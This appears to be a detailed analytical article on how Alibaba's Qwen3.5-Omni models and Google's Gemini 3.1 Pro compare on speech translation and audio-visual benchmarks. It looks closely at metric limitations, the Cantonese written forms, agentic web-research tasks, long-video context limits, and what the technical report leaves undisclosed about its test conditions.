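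The team says in the main text that Qwen3.5-Omni "consistently outperforms" Gemini in speech translation. This is fair for translation from Chinese and, with a few exceptions, from English, but wrong for translation into Chinese and into English, where Gemini has the higher average. In the appendix, the team acknowledges that Gemini has "a slight edge" in translation into Chinese. For translation into English, it mentions only that Plus leads in "key" languages such as Portuguese and Indonesian.

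The smaller model, Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, scores 29.4 overall, below both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Google's smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash (about 31.7). Gemini 3 Flash is ahead of it in all four averages.

### Strong from English, weaker into English

Plus leads in more languages than Gemini when translating into English, but by less. Its average lead is 1.4 points, while Gemini's is 2.9. Gemini's largest leads are in Swahili, Gujarati and Kannada:

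| Language | Into English: Plus | Into English: Gemini | From English: Plus | From English: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 35.0 | 42.6 | 36.3 | 32.1 |
| Gujarati | 33.4 | 40.3 | 23.8 | 21.0 |
| Kannada | 26.4 | 33.1 | 20.0 | 16.1 |
| Punjabi | 33.0 | 38.3 | 26.1 | 24.1 |
| Estonian | 35.7 | 40.1 | 30.8 | 31.4 |
| Portuguese | 49.4 | 47.7 | 51.2 | 47.3 |
| Italian | 34.4 | 30.8 | 32.7 | 31.9 |

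Gemini's average lead in translation into English comes entirely from the eight South Asian languages in the test. Across these languages, Plus trails by 3.3 points into English but leads by 3.1 from English. Urdu is the only one where Plus leads in both directions.

The recognition results mostly rule out mishearing as the cause of Plus's weaker translations. Plus transcribes Swahili, Gujarati and Kannada slightly more accurately than Gemini, and the same is true of 15 of the 24 languages that Gemini translates better into English. But Plus makes clearly more transcription errors than Gemini in Estonian and Latvian, so mishearing may well be part of the problem there.

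A model can also transcribe words without being able to translate them. Swahili spelling is so regular that a person who knows the rules could take down *ninasoma kitabu* from dictation without knowing that it means "I am reading a book". Plus may have learned to spell these languages from large amounts of transcribed speech while learning less about what the words mean.

*Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) provides some support for this from a different task, conversations in ten languages. Replacing all the audio with correct transcripts raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate by 6.4 percentage points and left Qwen3.5-Omni's unchanged. With the transcripts, Qwen3.5-Omni scored 73.7 and Gemini 86.1, so Qwen3.5-Omni's problem on that test was how it responded to the words rather than its speech recognition.

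Plus beats Gemini at writing Swahili, Gujarati and Kannada, which counts against this explanation. A model that was weaker in Swahili should translate worse both into and out of it, and writing a language is usually harder than understanding it.

BLEU may explain part of the contradiction. Gemini 3 Flash has the same average as Gemini 3.1 Pro when translating from English (31.8) and nearly the same from Chinese (19.5 against 19.6), but it scores 0.8 points lower when translating into English. If BLEU measured skill well in the first two directions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the larger model, should lead there too. Perhaps both models word their translations more freely than the references do, which would lower their scores regardless of their skill in the language.

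Memorized English references might also affect the scores. FLEURS took English sentences from public websites, and translators produced the versions in other languages. A model that saw the original during training can sometimes reproduce its wording even if it only partly understands the Swahili sentence. Gemini might do this more often than Plus, or it might benefit from reasoning before it answers.

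Weaker understanding still seems the most likely reason for Plus's largest deficits, though the evidence is indirect. Having Plus translate the correct Swahili transcripts as text would be a fairly easy way to test this. If its score stayed near 35, its knowledge of the language would be the limit. If its score rose to Gemini's level, the problem would be how the model connects Swahili speech with meaning.

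### Cantonese

The largest gaps in the translation tables all involve Cantonese:

| Direction | Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English into Cantonese | 40.1 | 25.5 | 14.6 |
| Chinese into Cantonese | 36.7 | 23.7 | 13.0 |
| Cantonese into Chinese | 36.8 | 21.2 | 15.6 |
| Cantonese into English | 30.3 | 27.7 | 2.6 |

The Qwen team presents these results as a sign of "robust optimization for complex Asian linguistic structures". But the gap is small for translations into English, so Gemini seems to understand spoken Cantonese nearly as well as Plus does. It loses most of its points when it has to write Chinese.

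Cantonese speakers have two ways of writing. One follows everyday speech, and the other is standard written Chinese, which is based on Mandarin and is usual in formal texts. "They are not at home" is 佢哋唔喺屋企 in the first and 他們不在家 in the second. The two sentences share no characters, so if one is the reference and a model writes the other, nothing matches. The choice between traditional and simplified characters can lower the score further, as it can in speech recognition.

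Gemini's score from Cantonese into Chinese is especially suspicious. Cantonese is the closest relative of Mandarin in the test, so this should be one of the easier directions, but Gemini scores only 21.2. Its lowest score into Chinese from any other language is 33.5. Gemini may sometimes leave the sentence in Cantonese or write it in traditional characters. Gemini 3 Flash shows the same pattern, scoring 22.4 from Cantonese into Chinese and 26.3 into English.

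How serious this is depends on what Gemini wrote. Colloquial Cantonese is a bad translation for a user who asked for Mandarin, but good Mandarin in traditional characters may be fine. The technical report includes no sample translations and doesn't say which written form the team asked for. Converting both models' answers to the same script before scoring would remove some of the uncertainty.

If most of the gap comes from the written form, the 2.6-point gap in translation into English is a better guide to Plus's real advantage in Cantonese. Without Cantonese, Plus's overall lead falls from 0.7 to 0.5 points, and Gemini's lead in translation into Chinese grows from 0.5 to 0.8.

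Javanese may be a similar case. Plus leads by 10.4 points when translating from English into Javanese, but Gemini leads by 2.5 in the other direction. Javanese has several levels of politeness with different vocabularies. "I eat rice" is *aku mangan sega* to a friend and *kula nedha sekul* in polite speech, again with no words in common. Gemini 3 Flash scores 22.1 when translating from English, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro scores only 16.4, which would be odd if the score depended mainly on how well each model knows Javanese.

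### Scores closer to human judgement

Researchers now often use learned metrics alongside BLEU or instead of it. COMET, one of the best known, is a neural network trained on people's ratings of translations. It takes the original, the translation and usually a reference translation, then predicts how highly a person would rate the translation. It can score "departs" nearly as high as "leaves", so it is better suited than BLEU to comparing two models with different styles.

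The Qwen team reports only BLEU, although COMET works on the same data. *Parameter- and Bandwidth-Efficient Edge--cloud Many-to-Many Speech-to-Text Translation* (2026) gives COMET scores on FLEURS for English speech into 44 languages, including results for the older Qwen3-Omni and Google's smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The same test with Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro would show whether Plus leads from English only because its output matches the reference wording more closely.

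*VoxSumm* (2026) comes closer to the comparison in question. It covers Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-Omni, which listened to English news and summarized it in 24 other languages. A relative of COMET called xCOMET scored the summaries:

| Language | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Omni | Gemma4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 0.285 | 0.258 | 0.215 |
| Chinese | 0.327 | 0.275 | 0.241 |
| Swahili | 0.267 | 0.193 | 0.202 |
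| Gujarati | 0.254 | 0.179 | 0.200 |
| Average of 24 | 0.279 | 0.220 | 0.211 |

Gemini leads in all 24 languages. Qwen3-Omni does relatively well in Vietnamese and Chinese, but in Swahili and Gujarati it falls behind even Gemma4-12B, a small Google model. So the previous Qwen model was weak at writing the languages in which Plus now beats Gemini on BLEU. Plus is much larger and may have improved. Summarizing is also a different task from translating, and xCOMET was not designed to score summaries, so we can't tell from these results how much of Plus's lead is real.

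Human ratings are the best check, and they don't always agree with automatic scores. For the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), professional translators marked the errors in written translations by two generations of Google models, in ten language pairs. Their ratings mostly confirmed the newer model's lead on automatic metrics, but they rated the two models equal when translating into German and the newer one worse from Japanese into English. A BLEU lead of a point or two in a single language is therefore not a safe reason to choose a model.

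Metrics that use only text can't detect some mistakes. "I'm tired" is *je suis fatigué* in French if a man says it and *je suis fatiguée* if a woman does, and a listener can tell which is right only from the voice. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) therefore tests metrics that also use the recording. Such mistakes matter a good deal in conversation, but less in FLEURS, where volunteers read out sentences that other people wrote.

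### Separate programs and live translation

The comparison also leaves out the traditional method, in which one program transcribes the speech and another translates the transcript. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) compared three systems that translate speech directly with three chains of this kind built on the same speech recognizers. The chains generally did better, and only one direct system, based on OpenAI's Whisper, was competitive. All six were older, specialized systems, so Plus could still beat a good chain.

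In May, Alibaba released a model for simultaneous interpreting, which translates while the speaker is still talking. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5-LiveTranslate* says the model is built on Qwen3.5-Omni and claims it translates the FLEURS recordings more accurately than the main commercial speech models. It understands 60 languages, speaks 29 and lags the speaker by an average of 2.8 seconds. Users can give it up to 1,000 names and technical terms in advance, and it can use a camera image to choose between two meanings of a word. FLEURS tests neither feature, since its recordings are single sentences without pictures.

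## How do the two compare when sound and picture must be used together?

Gemini 3.1 Pro is somewhat better than Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus at tasks that combine sound and picture, and much better when the task also involves searching the web. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus writes more complete descriptions of videos. On short everyday clips, their results are too close to say which is better.

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* has eight audio-visual benchmarks, and Gemini leads on five of them. All scores are percentages:

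| Test | Task | Plus | Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gap, Plus to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyOmni | Answer questions about short everyday clips | 84.6 | 81.8 | 82.7 | +1.9 |
| WorldSense | Answer questions about many kinds of video | 62.8 | 57.9 | 65.5 | −2.7 |
| AVUT | Answer questions that depend on a video's sound | 85.0 | 81.4 | 85.6 | −0.6 |
| AV-SpeakerBench | Work out who says and does what | 71.3 | 65.2 | 75.1 | −3.8 |
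| Video-MME | Answer questions about videos of up to an hour | 83.7 | 79.3 | 89.0 | −5.3 |
| Qualcomm IVD | Answer spoken questions about a camera picture | 68.5 | 66.3 | 66.2 | +2.3 |
| Omni-Cloze | Describe a video in detail | 64.8 | 63.0 | 57.2 | +7.6 |
| OmniGAIA | Solve research tasks with web search | 57.2 | 33.9 | 68.9 | −11.7 |

### The claim of parity

The Qwen team claims that Plus matches Gemini in audio-visual understanding overall. Whether the averages support this depends on which tests go into them:

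| Tests included | Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 72.2 | 73.8 |
| Without OmniGAIA | 74.4 | 74.5 |
| Without OmniGAIA and Omni-Cloze | 76.0 | 77.4 |
| The five in the March chart | 73.1 | 71.4 |
| The three missing from the March chart | 70.7 | 77.7 |

OmniGAIA could reasonably be left out, since it tests web research as much as understanding. The two models almost tie on the remaining seven tests, but only because of Omni-Cloze, the only test of description. On the other six, which consist purely of questions about videos, Gemini leads by 1.4 points. It would be more accurate to call the models close, with Gemini slightly ahead, than to call them equal.

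The March bar chart made Plus look better because, as reproduced by The Decoder, it showed only five of the eight tests and left out the three where Plus trailed Gemini by the most. Alibaba did release some of the omitted results. A day after the release, Dogra (2026), in *Qwen3.5-Omni is here! Scaling up to a Native Omni-modal AGI*, reported that Gemini was ahead on Video-MME and OmniGAIA, with the same scores as in the later technical report.

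The team's written discussion in April is selective too. It covers the three tests that Plus won and the near tie on AVUT, and it gives Plus's 57.2% on OmniGAIA but not Gemini's 68.9%. It omits WorldSense, AV-SpeakerBench and Video-MME, although all three are in the table.

### Tasks that also need the web

OmniGAIA shows the largest gap between the two models of the eight benchmarks. *OmniGAIA* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) contains 360 tasks for AI agents, which are models that work through several steps on their own and use tools. Each task includes either a video with sound or images with separate audio recordings. The agent can search the web, open pages and run code, and it must give a short answer without multiple-choice options.

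Suppose a video shows a man in front of a bridge who says he moved to the city in 1988, and the question is how long the bridge had been open by then. The agent has to recognize the Sydney Harbour Bridge in the picture, catch the year in the speech, find online that the bridge opened in 1932, and subtract to get 56 years. The question deliberately omits the bridge's name. Li and colleagues blur names and details in this way so that an agent can't skip steps by searching for them directly.

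They built the tasks largely with other models. Gemini 3 Flash described the videos and recordings and noted when each event happened. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese language model, linked the events to each other and to facts from the web, then turned the links into questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro screened the questions, and three graduate students checked those that remained against the original media.

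This could favour Gemini a little. If Gemini 3 Flash misses a faint voice or a small sign, no question will depend on that detail, and the students' check can't add one. The advantage can't be overwhelming, though, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only 51.7% of the tasks.

DeepSeek-V3.2 also judges the agent's final answer by comparing it with the correct one. It accepts differences in wording, such as "56" versus "fifty-six years". The agent gets one attempt and no credit for reasoning that goes wrong at the last step.

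Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 248 of the 360 tasks and Plus solved 206. This 11.7-point lead has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini's score is plausible, since Li and colleagues measured 62.5% for its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, but the Qwen team changed some prompt settings, so the two Gemini scores are not strictly comparable.

#### Where models fail

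Li and colleagues sorted the mistakes of several models by type. These are the shares of tasks with each kind of mistake, in percent, and one task can have several:

| Mistake | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3-Omni after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective use of tools | 35.3 | 81.1 | 59.4 |
| Reasoning | 15.8 | 79.7 | 64.4 |
| Seeing | 15.3 | 31.7 | 30.3 |
| Hearing | 14.4 | 33.9 | 31.9 |

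The older Qwen model misheard and misread things about twice as often as Gemini 3 Pro, but its reasoning went wrong five times as often. It also averaged only 0.2 tool calls per task, compared with 4.4 for Gemini 3 Flash, so it mostly tried to answer without looking anything up. However, many runs with more than ten calls also failed because the model kept searching without getting closer to the answer.

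Li and colleagues further trained Qwen3-Omni, first on successful attempts at similar tasks and then on failed attempts in which another model had corrected the earliest mistake. Its score rose from 13.3% to 20.8%. Mistakes with tools fell by more than 20 points, while mistakes in seeing and hearing fell by only one or two, so it seems a model can learn to use tools better without perceiving any better. The Qwen team also worked on tool use for Qwen3.5-Omni, which probably explains much of the jump from Qwen3-Omni's 13.3% to Plus's 57.2%.

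Size alone doesn't help much. LongCat-Flash-Omni, with 560 billion parameters, scored 11.1%, slightly less than Qwen3-Omni with 30 billion.

#### Why does Flash do so badly?

Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash solved only 33.9% of the tasks. The Qwen team doesn't explain why, but poor perception is unlikely to be the main cause, because Flash is only 2.8 points behind Plus on DailyOmni. The technical report shows much larger gaps on some text-only tests. Flash scores 59.0 against 84.4 for Plus on problems from a mathematics competition, and 46.4 against 59.6 on questions about long documents. A search agent needs to be good at both reasoning and reading long documents, because it has to plan its steps while text from web pages accumulates in its input.

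Small weaknesses also multiply over several steps. If a task has four steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of solving the task is

p × p × p × p = p⁴.

With p at 91%, the chance of solving a task is 69%. It falls to 57% with p at 87%, and to 33% with p at 76%. These chances are close to the scores of Gemini, Plus and Flash, respectively. Real tasks vary in length and their steps aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a model that is moderately worse at each step can solve about half as many tasks.

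#### How much does the combination of sound and picture matter?

OmniGAIA's tasks require information from both sound and picture, but a model doesn't always have to process them together. Li and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash only the pictures and let it send questions about the sound to a separate copy of itself. Its score fell from 51.7% to 50.0%, a difference of six tasks, which could easily be chance. When it had only the sound and could ask about the pictures, its score fell to 43.3%.

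The OmniGAIA paper concludes that strong agents do best when they receive all inputs directly. The evidence for this is strong for pictures but weak for sound. This means Gemini's large lead over Plus on OmniGAIA reflects planning and research more than the ability to connect what it hears with what it sees.

A newer system, Orchestra-o1-GPT-5 from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, has since passed both models. In June 2026 it was first on the leaderboard that Li and colleagues maintain, with 72.8%. It did particularly well on the hardest tasks, scoring 56.4% against 38.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. Plus was third, based on the score from the technical report. Gemini 3.1 Pro was not listed.

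### Long videos

Gemini's 5.3-point lead on Video-MME is its most secure lead on ordinary questions. The benchmark has 2,700 multiple-choice questions about 900 videos, which last from 11 seconds to an hour. The standard error of the gap is about 0.9 points. Questions about the same video aren't independent, but even if each video counted as a single question, the standard error would be only 1.6 points.

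Sound plays a small part in this test. Plus scored 81.9% on silent versions of the videos and 83.7% with sound. The technical report gives no silent score for Gemini, but much of Gemini's lead could come from better use of the pictures.

Plus's limit on video length may be part of the problem. Its context window of 256,000 tokens holds about 400 seconds of 720p video at one frame per second, or roughly 640 tokens per second. An hour-long video leaves about 71 tokens per second, a ninth as many, so the model must receive fewer frames or much less detailed ones. At one frame every nine seconds, a caption that stays on screen for five seconds has a 44% chance of falling between two frames.

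According to Google's developer documentation, models with a million-token window can take about an hour of video at default resolution, or three hours at low resolution. A million tokens spread over an hour is about 280 per second. Google's models can therefore take longer videos than Plus partly because their window is larger and partly because they use fewer tokens per second than Plus does at 720p.

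The results roughly fit the idea that Plus has trouble with longer videos. It leads on DailyOmni, whose clips last 30 or 60 seconds according to Li and colleagues. It trails by 2.7 points on WorldSense (videos of up to 11 minutes) and by more on Video-MME (up to 60 minutes) and OmniGAIA (up to 39 minutes). This pattern is only suggestive, because the tests differ in many other ways. Separate Video-MME scores for short and long videos would be a much better check, but the Qwen team reports only the total.

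#### Matching sounds to frames

A model also has to match each sound to the right frame. Suppose a glass breaks 12.4 seconds into a video. Plus receives sound in units of 160 milliseconds, so the crash falls in the unit from 12.32 to 12.48 seconds. At one frame per second, the nearest pictures are from 12 and 13 seconds. The first shows the glass whole and the second shows it in pieces on the floor, so the model has to infer that the crash came from the glass.

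Qwen3-Omni marked time with position numbers spaced 80 milliseconds apart. An hour of video needs 45,000 of them, and at one frame per second only about one in 12 has a picture, so they became too sparse on long videos. This method also needed training videos at many different frame rates. For Qwen3.5-Omni, the team instead wrote the time in seconds before each piece of video and at random intervals in audio-only recordings.

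The written times take up slightly more of the context window. The team says they help the model track time more precisely, which is plausible given Plus's accurate timing on songs, but the technical report doesn't compare scores with and without them. They also can't restore anything that happened between two frames.

In the main stage of its pretraining, Plus learned from 0.29 trillion tokens of video with sound, about 7% of the total, and 1.99 trillion tokens of sound alone, nearly half. This imbalance could help explain why Plus leads Gemini on many audio tests but not on most audio-visual ones. This is only a guess without similar figures from Google.

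### Who said what?

AV-SpeakerBench has 3,212 four-option questions about people talking in videos. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026), a study of how models combine hearing and sight, explains how the questions force a model to use both. Each question has an anchor, which identifies a moment or a person, and a target, which the model has to find.

For example, a question might ask who speaks right after the woman in the green coat sits down. The model has to find that moment in the picture and then listen for the voice. Another might ask what a man is doing when someone says "we're late", so the model has to find the words in the sound and then look at the picture. The 12 tasks include recognizing a speaker (422 questions), detecting who is speaking (427) and counting things that people say (288).

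Gemini leads by 3.8 points, or about 122 questions. That is more than three standard errors, so Gemini is almost certainly better at this test.

Part of Plus's problem may be that it has trouble telling voices apart, which would make it harder to match voices with faces. When the Qwen team tested Plus on audio-only conversations, the model often credited words to the wrong speaker, even though it transcribes Mandarin meetings accurately.

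The frame rate could matter too. According to *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026), AV-SpeakerBench requires models to use lip movements and facial behaviour along with the voice. People speak several syllables per second, so a model that receives one frame per second can't follow their lips. It has to rely on cues that change more slowly, such as who is facing the camera or gesturing. The Plus model can take in frames at different rates, but the technical report doesn't specify the rate used for this test.

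### Short clips and spoken questions

The two models score close to each other on the remaining question tests. One of these, DailyOmni, has 1,197 multiple-choice questions about 684 clips of everyday life, and many depend on timing. For example, a model might have to identify which step of a cooking video is on the screen when a timer rings. All the options are steps that appear in the video, so the picture alone isn't enough to answer.

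Plus leads on DailyOmni by 1.9 points, or 23 questions, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The Qwen team calls this a state-of-the-art result, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

WorldSense covers a wider range of videos, including music, sport and films, with 3,172 questions about 1,662 videos. Gemini's lead of 2.7 points is a little over two standard errors, so it is fairly secure. Both models score much lower on WorldSense than on DailyOmni. Plus gained 8.8 points on each test over Qwen3-Omni, which scored 54.0% on WorldSense and 75.8% on DailyOmni in the comparison by Li and colleagues.

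AVUT focuses on sound. *Audio-centric Video Understanding Benchmark without Text Shortcut* (2025) describes the benchmark's tasks, which include counting how often a sound occurs and finding facts in what people say, such as when a speaker would travel from Central Africa to the farthest edge of Norway. Another task is to transcribe only the person with a certain appearance, and it is scored by word error rate. The Qwen team gives a single percentage for AVUT, so the team probably used only the multiple-choice tasks. The 0.6-point gap is effectively a tie, because a test would need about 28,000 questions for a gap that small to reach two standard errors.

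Qualcomm IVD is the closest of the eight tests to a video call with an assistant. People point a camera at something and ask about it aloud, for example by holding up fingers and asking how many there are. It is the only one of the tests with spoken questions, so Plus's strength in speech recognition may help.

Plus beats Gemini on this test by 2.3 points, which the Qwen team calls "a substantial margin". With about 2,900 clips, that is slightly less than two standard errors, so Plus is probably better, but not by much. The team's discussion doesn't mention Gemini's larger leads on WorldSense, AV-SpeakerBench, Video-MME and OmniGAIA.

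### Describing a video

Plus's clearest win is on Omni-Cloze, a test that members of the Qwen team helped create. The model being tested writes a detailed description of a video. A separate language model then uses only that description to fill the gaps in a prepared text about the video, and the score is the share of gaps it fills correctly. If the text reads "a dog barks while a man in a ___ jacket opens the gate", the description has to mention the colour of the jacket.

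Plus's 7.6-point lead would be more than two standard errors even with only 330 independent gaps, but Plus may not understand the videos better. Gemini may detect the jacket but omit its colour to keep the description short and easy to read. If so, asking for more detail could raise its score.

Flash's results support this explanation. It beats Gemini by 5.8 points on Omni-Cloze but trails on all five tests with written questions, by nearly ten points on two of them. A model with weaker comprehension than Gemini can hardly describe more unless it has learned to write more thorough descriptions. The Qwen team did design Qwen3.5-Omni to produce descriptions as detailed as a film script, with times, characters and sounds.

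Such descriptions are useful in their own right. In one of Alibaba's demonstrations, covered by The Decoder, Plus lists every speaker, cut and sound in a three-minute documentary about lions. In another, it makes a table of violent scenes in video games, with times and risk levels. It can also write code from a video and spoken instructions, and built a working snake game this way. None of the eight tests measures this coding ability.

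### Newer models

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, released in September, improved much more at using tools and following long videos than at understanding short clips. The Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *가격은 5분의 1인데 오디오는 더 잘 알아듣는다…중국 AI 기업의 도전장*, reports the new scores and most of the gains, from which the scores for Plus follow:

| Test | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DailyOmni (short clips) | 84.6 | 85.1 |
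| OmniVideoBench (videos of up to 33 minutes) | 53.8 | 63.4 |
| LongAudioSpan (long recordings) | 74.4 | 82.7 |
| WildClawBench-MM (agent tasks with sound and video) | 34.5 | 71.0 |

Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash's gain over Plus on DailyOmni amounts to about six questions. Those two models and Gemini 3.1 Pro are all within 2.4 points of each other on that test, so it no longer separates leading models well. The larger gains on the other tests may come partly from reasoning, since Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash reasons before it answers unless the user turns this off, and Plus can't reason first.

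The new model accepts videos of up to two hours and has a context window of a million tokens. Alibaba says 720p video with sound, at one frame per second, costs about $0.20 per hour. At $0.15 per million tokens, that implies about 1.3 million tokens per hour, so the window would hold about 45 minutes at that quality. That is nearly seven times as much as Plus's window holds, but a two-hour video would still have to lose some detail to fit.

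Alibaba also found a way to avoid processing the whole video. The model starts from the question, skims the video at low detail, then looks and listens more closely where the answer is likely to be. If someone asks what a speaker announced at the end of a long meeting, the model can skip most of the first hour. This method raised the score on OmniVideoBench from 63.4% to 67.8% and cut token use by 46%, from about 146,000 to 79,000. Li and colleagues used a similar method in their agent, which could request a particular stretch of a video or part of an image.

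In another of Alibaba's experiments, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash spent 12 hours improving a small, older Qwen model. It reduced that model's character error rate in Sichuanese, a Chinese dialect, from 25.79% to 15.30%, as 凤凰网科技 reports.

Google has also released newer models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash. Alibaba claims only that Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash comes close to this model on audio-visual tasks, so Google appears to have kept a small lead even in Alibaba's own tests. But Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.75 per million input tokens, five times as much as Alibaba's model, and 송 reports that Google will double that introductory price on 1 January 2027.

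## Were the two models tested under the same conditions?

The Qwen team discloses too little to show whether it tested the two models under the same conditions. Differences in the undisclosed settings could easily account for a gap of a point or two, but they are much less likely to explain Plus's large leads in music and Chinese speech, or Gemini's lead on long videos.

The details that the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* does give are mostly in footnotes to its tables:

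| Condition | What the Qwen team discloses | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's reasoning level | Nothing | Questions that take several steps |
| Temperature (randomness of the answers) | Nothing | Stability, repetition in transcripts |
| Number of runs | Nothing | Small gaps |
| Prompts | Some details for SongFormBench and OmniGAIA | Form and length of answers |
| Judge model | OmniGAIA only | All four dialogue tests, Omni-Cloze |
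| Video settings | Only that Video-MME included the sound | Small text, brief events |
| Audio format | 16,000 samples per second for Qwen, nothing for Gemini | Music, high-pitched sounds |
| Clean-up of transcripts | MIR-1K only | Error rates |
| Gemini's exact version and test date | Nothing | Repeating the test |

The team is much more precise about the speech generators it compared with Plus. It used their official APIs in March 2026 and names each model and preset voice, such as GPT-Audio-2025-08-28 with the voice Alloy. The Gemini 3.1 Pro scores in the March announcement must come from the 39 days between that model's release and the announcement, which at least narrows down the version tested.

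Alibaba has given more detail about test conditions for other models. The model card for Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, has notes on individual tests, including the context window used for a web research test and the number of languages in a translation average. That average uses xCOMET instead of BLEU.

### Gemini reasons first and Qwen does not

Plus and Flash are both instruct models, which answer directly instead of reasoning at length first. Gemini 3.1 Pro can always reason before answering. According to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, it doesn't support the "minimal" reasoning level that some other Gemini 3 models have, and it defaults to the high level. Each level is an upper limit, and the model may reason less.

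The Qwen team therefore couldn't have turned Gemini's reasoning down to Plus's level. If it kept the default setting, Gemini ran on high, which Google Cloud's *Get started with Gemini 3* recommends for tasks such as multi-step planning. That would make Plus's wins more impressive, because Gemini was using its highest reasoning level. If the team chose low, the two models' reasoning levels were closer, but some of Plus's narrow leads might disappear with Gemini on a higher setting.

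Neither choice is unfair in itself. Comparing Plus with Gemini on high makes sense for a user who wants the best possible answer. Someone building a voice assistant may care more about how the two models compare at the same speed, which the technical report doesn't show.

Results within the Qwen family suggest that the effect of reasoning varies greatly from test to test. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, Qwen3.5-27B scores 86.0% and the much larger Plus scores 73.0%, probably because the smaller model reasons before answering. On the image questions in MMMU-Pro, the gap is only 1.1 points (75.0% against 73.9%). Reasoning also made almost no difference to the older Qwen3-Omni's score on MMAR. No single correction would therefore make the scores of Plus and Gemini comparable.

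For OmniGAIA, the team left out the instruction to think. If it did so for both models, this probably hurt Plus more, because Gemini reasons without being told to, while Plus can work through a problem only by writing the steps in its reply. This could explain some of Gemini's 11.7-point lead on that test.

### Temperature and repeated runs

Researchers often set the temperature to zero so that a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Google strongly recommends leaving it at 1.0 for Gemini 3 models and warns that a lower value can cause repetition or worse reasoning. Using a temperature of zero for both Plus and Gemini could therefore put Gemini at a disadvantage, even though it would look fair.

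Repetition would hurt scores most in speech recognition. Suppose a test has 1,000 recordings of 20 characters each, and the model gets stuck repeating itself in ten transcripts, adding 400 characters to each. Those 4,000 errors over 20,000 spoken characters add 20 percentage points to the error rate, even though 99% of the transcripts are unaffected. Gemini's 23.67% error rate on KeSpeech, the test of Mandarin and its dialects, could include errors of this kind, but there is no direct evidence that it does.

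At a temperature of 1.0, scores vary from run to run. If a model has an even chance of getting each of 200 questions right, and always gives the same answer to the other 800, the standard deviation of its score is

√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7 questions,

or 0.7 percentage points. For the gap between two such models it is about 1.0 point, nearly as large as Plus's 1.1-point lead on MMAU. Averaging four runs would halve it. The Qwen team doesn't say whether it ran any test more than once.

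Gemini has a separate setting for the number of tokens it uses per video frame. Google recommends up to 70 for most videos and 280 when the model has to read small text. Too low a setting could have lowered Gemini's scores on questions that depend on reading signs and captions. Since Gemini already leads on most of the audio-visual tests, a better setting would be more likely to widen its lead than to remove it.

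### Prompts and judges

On SongFormBench, both models received the same prompt, which specified a subtitle-like format for the times and a fixed list of labels. The fixed list is good practice because it keeps a model from losing points for writing "refrain" where the answer key has "chorus".

An identical prompt can still suit one model better. Suppose changes in wording shift each model's score at random, with a standard deviation of one point. If a team tries five prompts and keeps the one that works best for its own model, that model gains about 1.2 points on its rival on average. Nothing suggests that the Qwen team chose prompts this way, but any developer knows its own model best. An advantage of this size would hardly matter on SongFormBench, where Plus leads by more than 20 points on the strictest measure.

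Larger changes to the test procedure can affect scores much more than rewording a prompt usually would. In *Omni-Captioner*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the MMAR recordings and GPT-4o answer the questions from the descriptions alone. The score rose from 64.1% to 68.3% when an agent could use tools and ask follow-up questions about each recording before writing the description. This 4.2-point gain is larger than the 3.7-point gap between Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro on MMAR.

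Judge models add more uncertainty, because the Qwen team names only the judge it used for OmniGAIA, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. OmniGAIA's short answers leave little room for subjective grading, but the dialogue tests leave more. *CoSTA* explains that URO-Bench's own procedure uses different grading instructions for different types of task. A team that changes the judge or the instructions may therefore get different scores.

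In two of VoiceBench's seven parts, a judge marks answers from 1 to 5. If the judge gave Plus an extra 0.2 marks on average for its style, Plus would gain 4 points on each of those parts and about 1.1 points (8/7) on the total, roughly a quarter of its lead. A bias toward longer or more neatly formatted answers could have this effect, so the judge's name and instructions would be worth publishing.

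### Who made the tests?

Omni-Cloze, the test of video descriptions, has the closest links to Qwen. Its creators include Jin Xu, Yunfei Chu and Yuxuan Wang of the Qwen team, all core contributors to Qwen3.5-Omni. Another creator, Ruiyang Xu, was a research intern at Qwen and reports working on Qwen3-Omni and Qwen3.5-Omni, mainly on detailed descriptions and agents.

The larger problem is that Omni-Cloze's creators built it with the same method they used to produce training data for their own model, Omni-Captioner, and took the videos from the same public collection. An agent questioned several models about each video, compared their answers and wrote a long description. The creators based the gaps in the test on these descriptions. Omni-Captioner started out as Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which scored 16.6% on Omni-Cloze. After training, it scored 56.4%, beating Gemini 2.5 Pro by almost 13 points.

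That lead didn't carry over to other tests. When GPT-4o answered questions using only the two models' descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's were more useful:

| Test | Omni-Captioner | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Cloze | 56.4 | 43.6 |
| DailyOmni, from descriptions | 67.9 | 73.6 |
| WorldSense, from descriptions | 48.2 | 53.6 |
| Video-MME, from descriptions | 67.1 | 75.0 |

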